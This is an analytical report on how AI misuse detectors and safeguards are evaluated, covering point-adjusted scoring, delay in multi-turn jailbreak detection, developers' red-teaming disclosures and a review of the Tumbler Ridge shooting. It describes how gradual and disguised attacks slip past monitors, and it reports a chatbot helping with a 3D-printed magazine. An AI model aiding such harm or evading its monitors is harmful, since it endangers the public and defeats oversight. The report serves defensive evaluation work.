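Some scoring rules ignore how late an alarm is and also use knowledge of the whole episode to raise the score. The best-documented example is point adjustment, which comes from research on anomalies in time series such as a water plant's sensor readings. If a detector flags any moment in an anomalous segment, the tester counts every moment in that segment as detected. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which this raises recall from 0.20 to 0.79 and F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 without any change to the detector.

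The adjustment reintroduces hindsight because it counts the time before the first alarm as correctly detected. If a detector raises its only alarm in the last minute of an eight-hour fault, the tester credits it with detecting all eight hours. The tester can do this only because they know when the fault began.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, showed that random scores can produce a very high F1 under this rule. A detector that flags 1% of moments at random has a 99.3% chance of hitting a segment of 500 moments, just as a detector is likely to raise a false alarm somewhere in a long benign conversation. If 5% of moments are anomalous, the detector's adjusted precision is about 84% and its adjusted F1 about 0.91. Without the adjustment, its F1 is 0.02. Kim and colleagues found segments of 100 to 5,000 moments in the common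 benchmarks, so a length of 500 is ordinary.

Their experiments gave the same result on real data. As *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) summarises them, random scores had the highest adjusted F1 on most benchmarks, ahead of the leading methods, but the lowest unadjusted F1. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, repeated the check on artificial labels, where random scores had an adjusted F1 of 0.891. This fell to 0.28 when a segment counted as detected only if the detector had flagged at least 20% of it, and to 0.18 when the minimum was 50%.

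Lyu also tested newer measures on 250 real series. With each measure, a single random detector came within 10% of the best real detector's score on at most 11% of the series. With the best of 41 random attempts, that share rose to 98% for a measure that gives credit for alarms close to an anomaly and to 60% for AUROC, but only to 8% for the area under the precision-recall curve. Replacing point adjustment therefore solves much of the problem, unless researchers report only their best run.

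The original reason for point adjustment, as *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) explains, is sensible. A human operator who gets one alert can examine the segment and find the rest of the anomaly. But a 500-moment anomaly found this way is one detected event, so false alarms need to be counted in comparable units. Likewise, a tester who counts an account as caught when any of its messages sets off an alarm should count false alarms per account. The same survey describes a stricter variant of point adjustment in which an alarm counts only if it comes in the first k moments of the anomaly.

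### Three detectors on the payroll conversation

The table applies these measures to three detectors that each raise one alarm in the payroll conversation. The onset is turn 5, and the harm is complete at the end of turn 7. The early-risk costs count each turn as one post, and the last column treats turns 5 to 8 as the anomalous segment.

| Alarm | Caught at all | Delay from onset | Caught in time | Early-risk cost, deadline 5 | Early-risk cost, deadline 50 | Recall after point adjustment |
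|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 2 | Yes | −3 turns | No, premature | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Turn 6 | Yes | 1 turn | Yes | 0.73 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Turn 8 | Yes | 3 turns | No, too late | 0.95 | 0.00 | 100% |

Three of the columns do not distinguish turn 6 from turn 8. The early-risk cost with a deadline of five posts does, but it rates turn 2 clearly the best.

The alarm at turn 2 would have prevented the theft, but an honest payroll clerk could have sent the same first two messages. A detector that uses only the text would give both conversations the same score at that point. If 1,000 conversations open this way and two of them turn into phishing, the detector raises 998 false alarms to catch two cases. A measure calculated on the phishing conversation alone cannot include these false alarms.

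Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view from eRisk in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*. They set out nine properties a good measure should have and found that none of 37 existing measures has them all. One property is that an earlier alarm within an anomaly should score higher, other things being equal. Another is that the timing of a false alarm shouldn't matter, so an alarm just before onset is as bad as one at any other harmless moment. This second property follows from their assumption that the labels are correct. It is too strict for a misuse alarm at turn 4, because annotators often disagree about the onset by a turn or so, but it is reasonable for one at turn 2.

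An alarm at turn 2 could still be useful if it only sends the conversation to a second model, or if the detector has other evidence, such as an earlier warning to the same account.

### Waiting for more evidence

Statisticians have studied the same trade-off since the 1950s as sequential change detection. The classic method is the cumulative-sum rule, which adds up weak evidence until there is enough for an alarm. Let p₀(x) be the probability of an observation x in benign traffic and p₁(x) its probability after the onset of misuse. Starting from S = 0, the detector updates a running total at each turn:

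S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + ln[p₁(x)/p₀(x)]),

and raises an alarm when S(t) reaches a limit b. Because the total can't fall below zero, a long innocent history doesn't give a user credit to set against later misuse.

The average run length to a false alarm is how long such a detector runs, on average, on purely benign traffic before its first alarm. The expected delay is how long it takes, on average, to raise an alarm after the onset. If observations are independent, the average run length is at least e^b, while the expected delay is roughly b divided by the average evidence gained per turn after the onset. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds only a fixed number of turns to the delay.

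Suppose a filter marks 10% of benign messages as suspicious, and 60% of messages after the onset. Each suspicious message adds ln 6, or 1.79, to the total, and any other message subtracts 0.81, so the total rises by an average of 0.75 per turn after the onset. To guarantee an average of 10,000 benign turns between false alarms, the developer sets the alarm threshold b at 9.2, which gives an expected delay of about 12 turns. The payroll conversation has only four turns from the onset to the end, and even four suspicious messages in a row would add only 7.2.

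With evidence this weak, the rule works better for accounts with weeks of traffic than for short conversations. The calculation also assumes that the developer knows p₁ in advance. If a new kind of misuse produces fewer suspicious messages, the alarm will come later or not at all.

### Delay in conversations that become risky gradually

Few studies of AI safeguards measure delay, but a July 2026 study by Mishra and colleagues does. They generated 1,200 conversations of eight user turns each. Half build up to something harmful, for example by splitting a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions, and the other half are benign but cover the same topics. Their detector, CRA-Net, is a small neural network that tracks changes of topic, the accumulation of sensitive details and the model's declining tendency to refuse. A second version, CRA-Net DA, is trained further to keep it from relying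 on features specific to one type of attack.

Mishra and colleagues set each threshold to catch 90% of harmful conversations in separate validation data, then tested on 240 others:

| | AUROC | False positive rate | Turns remaining at first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.8% | 1.83 |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.919 | 29.2% | 3.65 |

CRA-Net DA raises its alarms almost two turns earlier than CRA-Net, but it flags 35 of the 120 benign conversations, while CRA-Net flags one. It may warn earlier partly or entirely because it flags conversations more readily. A fair comparison would set both detectors to the same false positive rate, as on Fawcett and Provost's curve, and then compare their delays.

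Mishra and colleagues also define "turns remaining" in two ways: in one place as turns left before the onset, and in their results as turns left before the end of the conversation. If they counted to the end, CRA-Net typically fires around turn 6, which could still be useful because the split-request attacks don't ask the model to combine the pieces until the last turn. If they counted to the onset, CRA-Net fires almost two turns before the misuse begins, and the alarms are premature.

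The low false positive rate also depended on the wording. When Mishra and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the templates behind the conversations, CRA-Net's false positive rate rose to 42.5% and its AUROC fell to 0.829. A version trained on the paraphrased data had an AUROC of 0.919 on attacks written by people, but it caught only 20.7% of those attacks at the threshold chosen on the generated data. Mishra and colleagues give no delays for either test.

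### Delay in distributed reconnaissance

In *SwarmReconGuard* (October 2026), Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya study attacks in which groups of AI agents map an online service through many accounts, each sending only a few ordinary requests. The accounts in the experiments follow fixed scripts, and no language model controls them. Tavakkoli and colleagues ran four benign and seven attack scenarios with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 accounts, repeating each combination ten times, for 440 runs in total.

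They measured exposure, the share of the service's resources the accounts had uncovered when the alarm came. For missed attacks they used the exposure at the end of the run, because averaging only over detected attacks would favour detectors that catch a few attacks early and miss the rest. Their results show how much this matters:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Median delay | Exposure at alarm or end |
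|---|---|---|---|
| Two scores averaged | 28.9% | 0.70 s | 6.16% |
| Likelihood ratio adjusted for traffic volume | 21.1% | 0.85 s | 6.04% |
| Hand-weighted rule | 32.1% | 0.90 s | 6.15% |
| Cumulative sum of likelihood ratios | 36.1% | 1.11 s | 4.89% |
| Simple likelihood ratio | 30.7% | 6.45 s | 6.15% |
| Cumulative sum of three combined scores | 29.3% | 35.74 s | 5.69% |

The fastest detector has the highest exposure, and the slowest has the second lowest. Every detector missed more than 60% of attacks, so the delays presumably cover only the detected ones. The slowest detector made 60 of its 82 detections in runs with 10,000 accounts. Those runs last about two minutes and probably uncover far more of the service than a run with ten accounts, so an alarm after 36 seconds can still prevent a lot of exposure.

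Most of the misses were attacks of a kind the detectors hadn't been trained on. The simple likelihood ratio caught all 80 attacks of the two familiar kinds but only 3% of the 200 others. The cumulative sum of likelihood ratios caught 75% of the familiar attacks and 20.5% of the others. Adding up evidence over time therefore helped with new attacks, but the detector still missed most of them.

Tavakkoli and colleagues chose their thresholds carefully, using the highest score in each of 299 separate benign runs. But the test had only 160 benign runs, so a false positive rate of 1.25% means two false alarms. The rate is also per run, so at the largest scale, where a run takes about two minutes, it would come to roughly nine false alarms a day.

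The detectors also had an advantage they wouldn't have in live service, because the laboratory data marked where each run began. In the attack runs, a cumulative sum could therefore start from zero when the attack began. On continuous traffic, the developer would have to decide when to reset the sum, and earlier benign activity could already have raised it or set off a false alarm.

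## What do AI developers disclose about how their live safeguards were tested?

Academic studies such as SwarmReconGuard contain enough detail for readers to identify where the results may be inflated. Companies that run misuse detectors on live traffic publish less about their tests, but four documents describe them at some length.

The newest document is OpenAI's September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for GPT-6 Astra. It describes monitors for misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Fast classifiers pick out conversations on these topics, and a language model trained for the purpose then blocks the reply or lets it through. Kramár and colleagues tested probes that check prompts to Gemini for cyberattacks. The other two documents cover Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological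 and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced them in *Constitutional Classifiers*, and Cunningham and colleagues described the classifiers' successor a year later.

The table shows what the main text of each document states on six points.

| | GPT-6 Astra monitors (September 2026) | Gemini probes (January 2026) | Constitutional Classifiers++ (January 2026) | Constitutional Classifiers (January 2025) |
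|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did the developer collect the test traffic, relative to the training data? | Not stated | Not stated, but no prompt is in both | Live traffic: afterwards. Attacks: not stated | Not stated, but some attack types are absent from training |
| Where did the threshold come from? | Not stated | Separate validation data | A 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat; not stated for the final system | The best detection rate on the paper's own attacks, within limits on false positives |
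| Did the detector receive prefixes or finished exchanges? | Not stated for the test | Complete prompts, without replies | Prefixes, but an alarm at any point counted | Prefixes of the reply |
| Who labelled the data, and when? | Subject experts and staff checked it; date not stated | Security experts labelled part of it; date not stated | Language models graded the replies; date not stated | Language models graded the replies; date not stated |
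| Did anyone look for misuse in unflagged live traffic? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| How long after onset did alarms come? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

"Not stated" means that outsiders can't check for leakage, but it isn't evidence of leakage. OpenAI calls its account a public summary of an internal report, which may well contain the missing answers, and a developer can test on later traffic without thinking it worth mentioning.

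The row on unflagged traffic contains the least information, although developers look for misuse in other ways. Google (2026) reports that after launch it monitors its products with automated systems and human reviewers, and examines logs, user feedback and signals from social media and trusted partners. These sources can reveal misuse that a detector missed, but they don't replace a random sample of unflagged traffic.

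### Dates and thresholds

OpenAI addresses leakage elsewhere in the same system card. It suspects that one of Astra's hacking scores is too high because the model already knew about old software flaws, so it built a second test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. It also retired a test of protein binding, partly because a variable name had let some versions of the model infer how many of the five candidates were correct. OpenAI describes no such precaution in the section on misuse monitors, although a monitor built on a language model can have the same problem.

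OpenAI tested the monitors on borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from live traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators, and synthetic conversations for behaviour that hadn't appeared in live traffic. The investigators' cases leave out misuse that nobody has found, which may make the monitors look better than they are. But OpenAI also made the test difficult on purpose, and the monitors may do better on ordinary misuse, so it is hard to say whether the result overstates or understates their performance.

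Kramár and colleagues give the clearest account of how a threshold was chosen. They set it using validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. They also trained each type of probe with 100 random seeds and kept the seed that did best on the validation data. Another seed often did much better on the test data, but they reported the result for the one they had kept.

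Kramár and colleagues also made the test data differ from the validation data. For example, the ordinary short prompts in the validation set had nothing to do with programming, while those in the test set were all about programming. This is a harder test than a random split and imitates the kind of change a deployed detector faces, but it doesn't measure how the probes' performance changes over time. They were less strict when showing how well a probe works together with a larger language model, where they tried a range of thresholds and plotted the results on the test data. They argue that this does little harm because they varied only one parameter. That is probably right, though the best point on such a curve will still slightly overstate performance.

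Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers, one for prompts and one for replies. They kept the combination that detected the most attacks in their own dataset without exceeding set false positive rates on two public collections of prompts. In the headline result, the guarded model refused more than 95% of 5,681 attacks from that dataset, all of types the classifiers hadn't trained on. The paper doesn't make clear whether Sharma and colleagues also used these attacks to choose the thresholds. If they did, the 95% is somewhat inflated. The refusal rate on Anthropic's own service doesn't have this problem, because they measured it on 5,000 random conversations that had no role in setting the thresholds.

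The successor paper makes a rarer comparison, between the false positive rate the developers aimed for and the rate they got. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of three earlier systems by targeting a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. On Anthropic's live traffic, these systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of queries. The change in traffic meant fewer refusals for users, but it also left the thresholds higher than the target required. Lower thresholds might have caught more attacks while keeping live refusals within 0.1%.

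### Alarms on unfinished replies

Anthropic's classifiers score a reply while the model writes it, but in the test by Cunningham and colleagues, a language model judged how harmful the complete reply was. An attack counted as stopped if the classifier raised an alarm anywhere in the reply, even late. The researchers acknowledge that this rule may make the attacks look less successful than they were.

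Having people attack the live system largely avoids this problem. The attackers can submit only text that reached them, so graders can still assess anything that got through before a late alarm.

During their tests, Sharma and colleagues found a deployment fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had raised an alarm. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the fault, because the classifier had worked correctly.

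OpenAI acknowledges a similar delay in another of Astra's monitors, which looks for harmful actions that the model takes on its own initiative. This monitor runs while the model works, without pausing it, and OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. The card doesn't give the usual length of this delay.

### Results on constructed attacks

Developers publish three kinds of result, and each answers a different question. The first is the detection rate on attacks that somebody wrote or collected for the test. It is useful for comparing two detectors on the same attacks, but it depends heavily on which attacks the developer included. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected shows how much:

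| Test data | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks applied to harmful requests | 98% |
| Harmful requests in very long prompts | 97% |
| Short harmful requests | 91% |
| Conversations that gradually become harmful | 74% |
| Harmful requests disguised by a language model | 58% |

Nobody has published what share of real attempts belongs in each row, so there is no single recall figure for live traffic. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model instructed to do the same job, caught 86% of the gradual conversations. A developer worried mainly about gradual conversations would rank the two detectors differently from one worried about known jailbreaks, of which Flash caught only 91%.

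Public datasets can resemble the task even less. OpenAI describes the second stage of Astra's monitoring as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, a safety model it has released. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the larger version had an F1 of 82.9% on a moderation dataset from 2022 and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a collection of chatbot prompts. These datasets cover general moderation, so the scores don't show how well a similar model recognises dangerous biology. The underlying language model may also have been trained on the 2022 examples.

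Attack success rates also need a baseline. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their public testing programme. The model gave a harmful answer to about 14% of them without the classifiers and 0.5% with them. The classifiers therefore stopped about 96% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, rather than 99.5%, because most of the prompts failed even without them.

### Results on real traffic

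The second kind of result is the flag rate on real traffic, which developers usually treat as a false positive rate because nearly all traffic is benign.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. Most of that improvement doesn't come from the final design. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older type of system with newer thresholds, it refused only 0.073% of live queries, and two intermediate designs refused fewer than the final one. The final design mainly saved computation, needing about a fortieth as much as one of those intermediate designs. The older figure is also less precise because it represents only 19 of 5,000 conversations.

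Anthropic has accepted far more false alarms on its most capable models. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards detect a sensitive topic, a less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early figure from Anthropic that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. If 4% of sessions had one, and one session in 10,000 involved misuse, at most one fallback in 400 would have been a response to misuse. A developer can more easily tolerate this many false alarms when users still get an answer instead of a refusal.

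Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. That figure doesn't show whether recall changed. If ten of every 1,000 old fallbacks were real misuse, the 150 that remain could include all ten or none. To measure the change in recall, Anthropic would have to run both versions on the same known cases of misuse.

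Anthropic later reported that Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, even though the company had chosen a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. It also reported finding no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. False positives affect ordinary users, while jailbreaks come from determined attackers, so neither result can substitute for the other.

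### Results of expert testing

In the third kind of test, skilled people try to defeat the complete system, often for money. The result shows how much effort an attack takes, which matters most when a single success could do great harm. It doesn't measure recall, because the testers try repeatedly, learn from each failure and report only their best attempts.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took part actively, and estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the task. No report answered all ten test questions in at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would have given. But the testers attacked a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The 0.38% rate came from a later version with different rules, which covered only chemical weapons and which these testers hadn't tried to defeat. The two headline results therefore describe different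 systems, though a reader could easily take them for one.

Cunningham and colleagues did put the same design through both. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when one method of attack produced detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older type, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
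| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on one vulnerability, which is very little evidence. If the system were as weak as the pair of classifiers, testers would still find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. If it were as weak as the rebuilt older system, they would do so about 12% of the time. These calculations treat the attempts as independent, which they aren't, so the real uncertainty is greater. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two systems. The results are fair evidence that the final system is hard to defeat, but weak evidence that it is harder to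 defeat than the one before it.

Test results also depend on who does the testing. No participant in the reward programme found an attack that worked against the pair of classifiers on every question, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

To test Astra's safeguards, OpenAI commissioned four private companies and gave them more information about the safeguards' decisions than an ordinary user would have. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search did find new ones, and OpenAI then took measures against them. Rerunning attacks after such a fix is worthwhile, but it only shows that the safeguard now handles attacks its developers know about.

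### Why the figures don't add up to precision

A reader may be tempted to take the recall from one of these tests and the false positive rate from another and calculate how many alarms are correct. Let π be the share of live queries that are misuse, r the recall on that misuse, and F the share of all live queries that the detector flags. Then

precision = π × r / F.

Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate F of 0.05%, or 500 flags per million queries. They don't report π, and their tests can't be used to estimate r because they measure success against paid attackers. The table shows how much the answer depends on these two missing values.

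| Misuse in a million queries | Precision if recall is 90% | Precision if recall is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8% | 1% |
| 100 | 18% | 10% |
| 400 | 72% | 40% |

All six results are consistent with the published flag rate. Recall on real misuse could be higher than in the tests because many offenders are less skilled than paid testers. It could also be lower because some offenders use methods nobody thought to test.

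Even a developer that knew π would need r and F measured on the same version of the system, at the same threshold and in the same unit. Sharma and colleagues measured refusals per conversation, while Cunningham and colleagues measured them per query.

A developer can avoid this calculation by having reviewers read a random sample of flagged exchanges to estimate the detector's precision. That estimate would be the easiest number to add to a system card.

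### Tests by outsiders

Some independent tests measure detection and false alarms together. SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, tested Astra with its safeguards on harmful and harmless biology requests. According to OpenAI's card, Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, compared with 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 99%. Because the card gives both rates, readers can see that Astra stopped more harmful requests but also refused almost five times as many harmless ones. These figures combine the model's own refusals with blocks by the safeguards, so they don't measure the monitors alone.

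Outsiders can test commercial detectors more freely. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) presents BELLS, a benchmark for systems that supervise language models. It sorts prompts by harmfulness (benign, borderline or harmful) and by whether they are direct or use a jailbreak, and it covers 11 categories of harm and three families of jailbreak. The specialised detectors recognised some known jailbreaks, but sometimes caught almost no harmful questions that were asked directly or with an unfamiliar technique. General language models that were simply asked whether a question was harmful did much better.

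This is the pattern to expect from detectors that have learned what past attacks look like, and a developer who tests only on familiar jailbreaks wouldn't notice it. But BELLS doesn't organise its prompts by date, so it can't show how quickly a detector becomes outdated. The models it tested are also more than a year old. Mariaccia and colleagues also found that some language models answered questions they had correctly identified as harmful, a weakness that a detector's score wouldn't reveal. This happened in up to 30% of cases for Claude 3.7 and more than half for Mistral Large.

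### The UK institute's principles

The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises what the institute asks of developers, in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards have to prevent, and which attackers they are meant to stop.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Collect evidence that they work, for example from expert attacks and tests on existing datasets, and have third parties gather or assess some of it.
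4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and give the reasons to outside reviewers.

The fourth step deals with time directly. The institute points out that a safeguard can be good enough at launch and fail later because new jailbreaks have appeared. But the summary doesn't cover whether the test data came after the training data, who chose the threshold and on what traffic, or whether alarms came before the harm. A developer could therefore follow all five steps while using a shuffled train-test split and one label per conversation.

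Regular reassessment could still solve much of the problem. If a developer leaves the detector and its threshold unchanged and tests them on traffic from the following months, the test data will be newer than the data used to build the detector and set its threshold. Reusing the original test set every few months wouldn't have this benefit. Cunningham and colleagues warn from their own experience that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can fit their safeguards to a limited set of cases. They recommend that people regularly attack the safeguards as well.

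### Why developers withhold details

One reason developers withhold details is that they can help attackers. OpenAI leaves such details out of its public summary and doesn't publish the scenarios it uses to test its biological safeguards, although it has shown those scenarios to selected outside experts. Sharma and colleagues also omit parts of their method to protect the system.

The other reason is privacy. A developer can't publish its users' conversations for others to check the labels, and if it hasn't kept them, nobody can replay or relabel them. OpenAI promises some customers that it will retain none of their data, and says it therefore can't always explain in detail why its monitor for the model's own misbehaviour stopped a conversation. Privacy also affects what developers train on. Sharma and colleagues used harmless examples from contractors instead of real users' conversations,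 which protects the users but makes the training data less like live traffic.

Both reasons are good, but they don't apply to everything in the first table. An attacker would gain very little from knowing that the test traffic came from the month after training, that the developer had fixed the threshold beforehand, or that reviewers had labelled conversations without knowing how they ended. These facts also reveal nothing about any user. The value of the threshold and the typical delay before an alarm are more sensitive, since an attacker might plan around them. A developer could give those two figures to outside reviewers in confidence, as OpenAI did with its scenarios, and publish the rest.

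## Does a review after an incident show that the detector should have caught it?

Outsiders often learn how a safeguard handled a particular user only after that user has hurt someone. Lawyers, journalists and coroners then read the old conversations, already knowing the outcome, and ask why nobody acted. Experiments going back half a century show that knowing an outcome changes how people judge the earlier evidence.

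### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked for the probability of each of four endings. Readers who didn't know the ending put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%. The effect was similar in groups told of a different ending. For example, people told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38%, compared with 21% among the uninformed readers. In a second experiment, the bias remained even when Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the ending. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies of hindsight bias and found a modest but consistent effect, averaging 0.39 standard deviations.

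Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a related error in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). Their participants rated other people's decisions, such as a doctor's choice to operate on a heart patient when 8% of such patients die from the operation. They rated the same decision lower when the patient died. They knew about the 8%, so misjudging the risk can't easily explain the difference. Those who were asked said the outcome shouldn't count, but it still influenced them. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the first of the five studies with 692 people and found a larger effect than the original, about 0.8 standard deviations.

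Professionals also make the mistake of judging a decision by its outcome. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases of injury. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

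Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) is probably the experiment closest to a developer's situation. Participants judged whether a city should pay for flood protection. Three quarters of those who judged beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who judged after a flood called the decision not to pay negligent, and instructions meant to counter hindsight bias made no significant difference.

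Some techniques reduce hindsight bias a little. Arkes and colleagues (1988) found less of it among neuropsychologists who first wrote down a reason for each possible diagnosis. A reviewer of a violent conversation could similarly note why the user might have been writing fiction. Hiding the outcome from the reviewer is more reliable.

No published experiment appears to have given reviewers the same chatbot conversation with and without its outcome. The nearest evidence comes from the medical study *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, in which language models made more unsupported claims when they had the complete record. We can reasonably expect a similar bias in misuse reviews, but nobody knows how large it is.

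### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) gave the company's version of events in a letter to the Canadian government. An automated system detected the first account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". According to Mother Jones (2026), the system had flagged extensive activity describing gun violence, and a group of employees debated whether to notify the police before company leaders decided against it.

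So the detector did raise an alarm. Most of the dispute is about what people did with it.

O'Leary gave the standard in the referral rule as "credible and imminent", but The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes an earlier OpenAI statement as requiring a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". A credible plan for an attack months away would qualify under the second wording but not the first. Without the internal rule as it stood in June 2025, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers applied it correctly.

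OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who come back, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public. Some of the most alarming conversations reported in the press took place after the ban. In September 2025, too late to inform the June decision, the shooter uploaded a photo of a 3D-printed ammunition magazine, and ChatGPT praised it and helped with a problem in its spring, according to a Mother Jones report summarised in *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (Owen, 2026).

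OpenAI had already made its referral criteria more flexible when O'Leary wrote her letter, 16 days after the attack. She wrote that OpenAI had worked with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", so at least part of the change apparently came before the shooting. The new criteria allow for users who don't discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds in the automated systems.

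Much of the evidence is still secret. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a California judge has ordered OpenAI to release most of the chat logs on 8 December, except conversations about weapons and explosives. The police investigation continues. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* reports that the inquest will examine the role of AI.

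### Was it a missed warning?

The employees' debate is the best evidence that it was, because it took place before anyone knew about the attack. British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, also alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. If a written recommendation from June 2025 exists, hindsight can't have influenced it.

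The content may also have been unusually specific. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) summarises a Mother Jones article reporting that OpenAI closed one account because the user had asked about mass killings targeting a famous, real shopping mall. The article's sources are anonymous, but if they are right, the real location makes it less likely that the questions were purely for fiction.

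There are also good reasons for doubt. The reported target was a mall, but the attack took place in a home and a school. Journalists have quoted the worst passages from the records of someone they already knew to be a killer, and other users may have written similar things without hurting anyone. OpenAI's leaders may have rejected many such recommendations that month, and the public doesn't know how many of those users turned out to be harmless. In a separate lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues it could not have known what the attacker planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

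Hindsight can also make OpenAI's decision look better than it was. The eight-month delay before the attack doesn't show that the reviewers were right not to see an imminent threat. They didn't know in June that an attack would come eight months later, so the delay is no evidence about how imminent the danger looked at the time.

*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports the province's claim that a telephone call could have prevented the attack. Whether that is true depends on what the police would have done with the information, and the answer would not settle whether referring the case was the right decision.

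The evidence so far suggests that the warning behind the referral decision was visible before hindsight, because OpenAI's employees took it seriously at the time. Whether the decision was a mistake depends on the unpublished conversations and on how they compare with other cases from the same month. The second account is a clearer failure because OpenAI had already decided that this person should not use ChatGPT. Failing to recognise her was a miss whether or not she went on to attack anyone, but one miss doesn't show how often the system fails to recognise returning users.

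### Ten attackers among 100 million users

An invented example shows why a flag raised before an attack seems much more informative afterward. Suppose an AI system has 100 million users, ten of whom will later commit an attack. A detector flags eight of those ten and 0.01% of everyone else.

| | Future attackers | Other users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | about 10,000 | about 10,008 |
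| Not flagged | 2 | about 99,990,000 | about 99,990,000 |

The detector flags 80% of attackers before they attack, but only 0.08% of its flags, or about one in 1,250, are for future attackers. The first figure is its recall and the second is its precision. A review after an attack starts from the attackers, so it shows only the recall.

Reporting all 10,008 users to the police would be hard to defend. But the 0.08% is an average over every flag, from a badly worded joke to a detailed plan, so it isn't enough to decide what to do about a specific, severe one. Suppose reviewers find that 100 of the flagged users asked how to carry out an attack at a real place, and that four of the eight attackers are among them. The probability of an attack in this group is 4%, about 50 times the average.

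Whether 4% is enough depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability that the user will attack, B the expected benefit of referring a real attacker and C the cost of referring a harmless person. A referral is worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × C.

The benefit, B, has to be more than 24 times the harm, C, at 4% and about 1,250 times at 0.08%. B takes into account the chance that the police would prevent the attack, and C includes the loss of privacy and the risk that a police visit goes badly. Many people would accept a ratio of 24 when several lives are at risk, but the police would also need the capacity to follow up all 100 referrals.

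A lower probability is enough to justify a milder response, such as having someone read the account, which OpenAI did in June 2025. A base rate can show that automatic referral would be a bad policy, but it isn't a justification for a poor decision by someone who has read a particular account.

### When a new rule "would have caught" the incident

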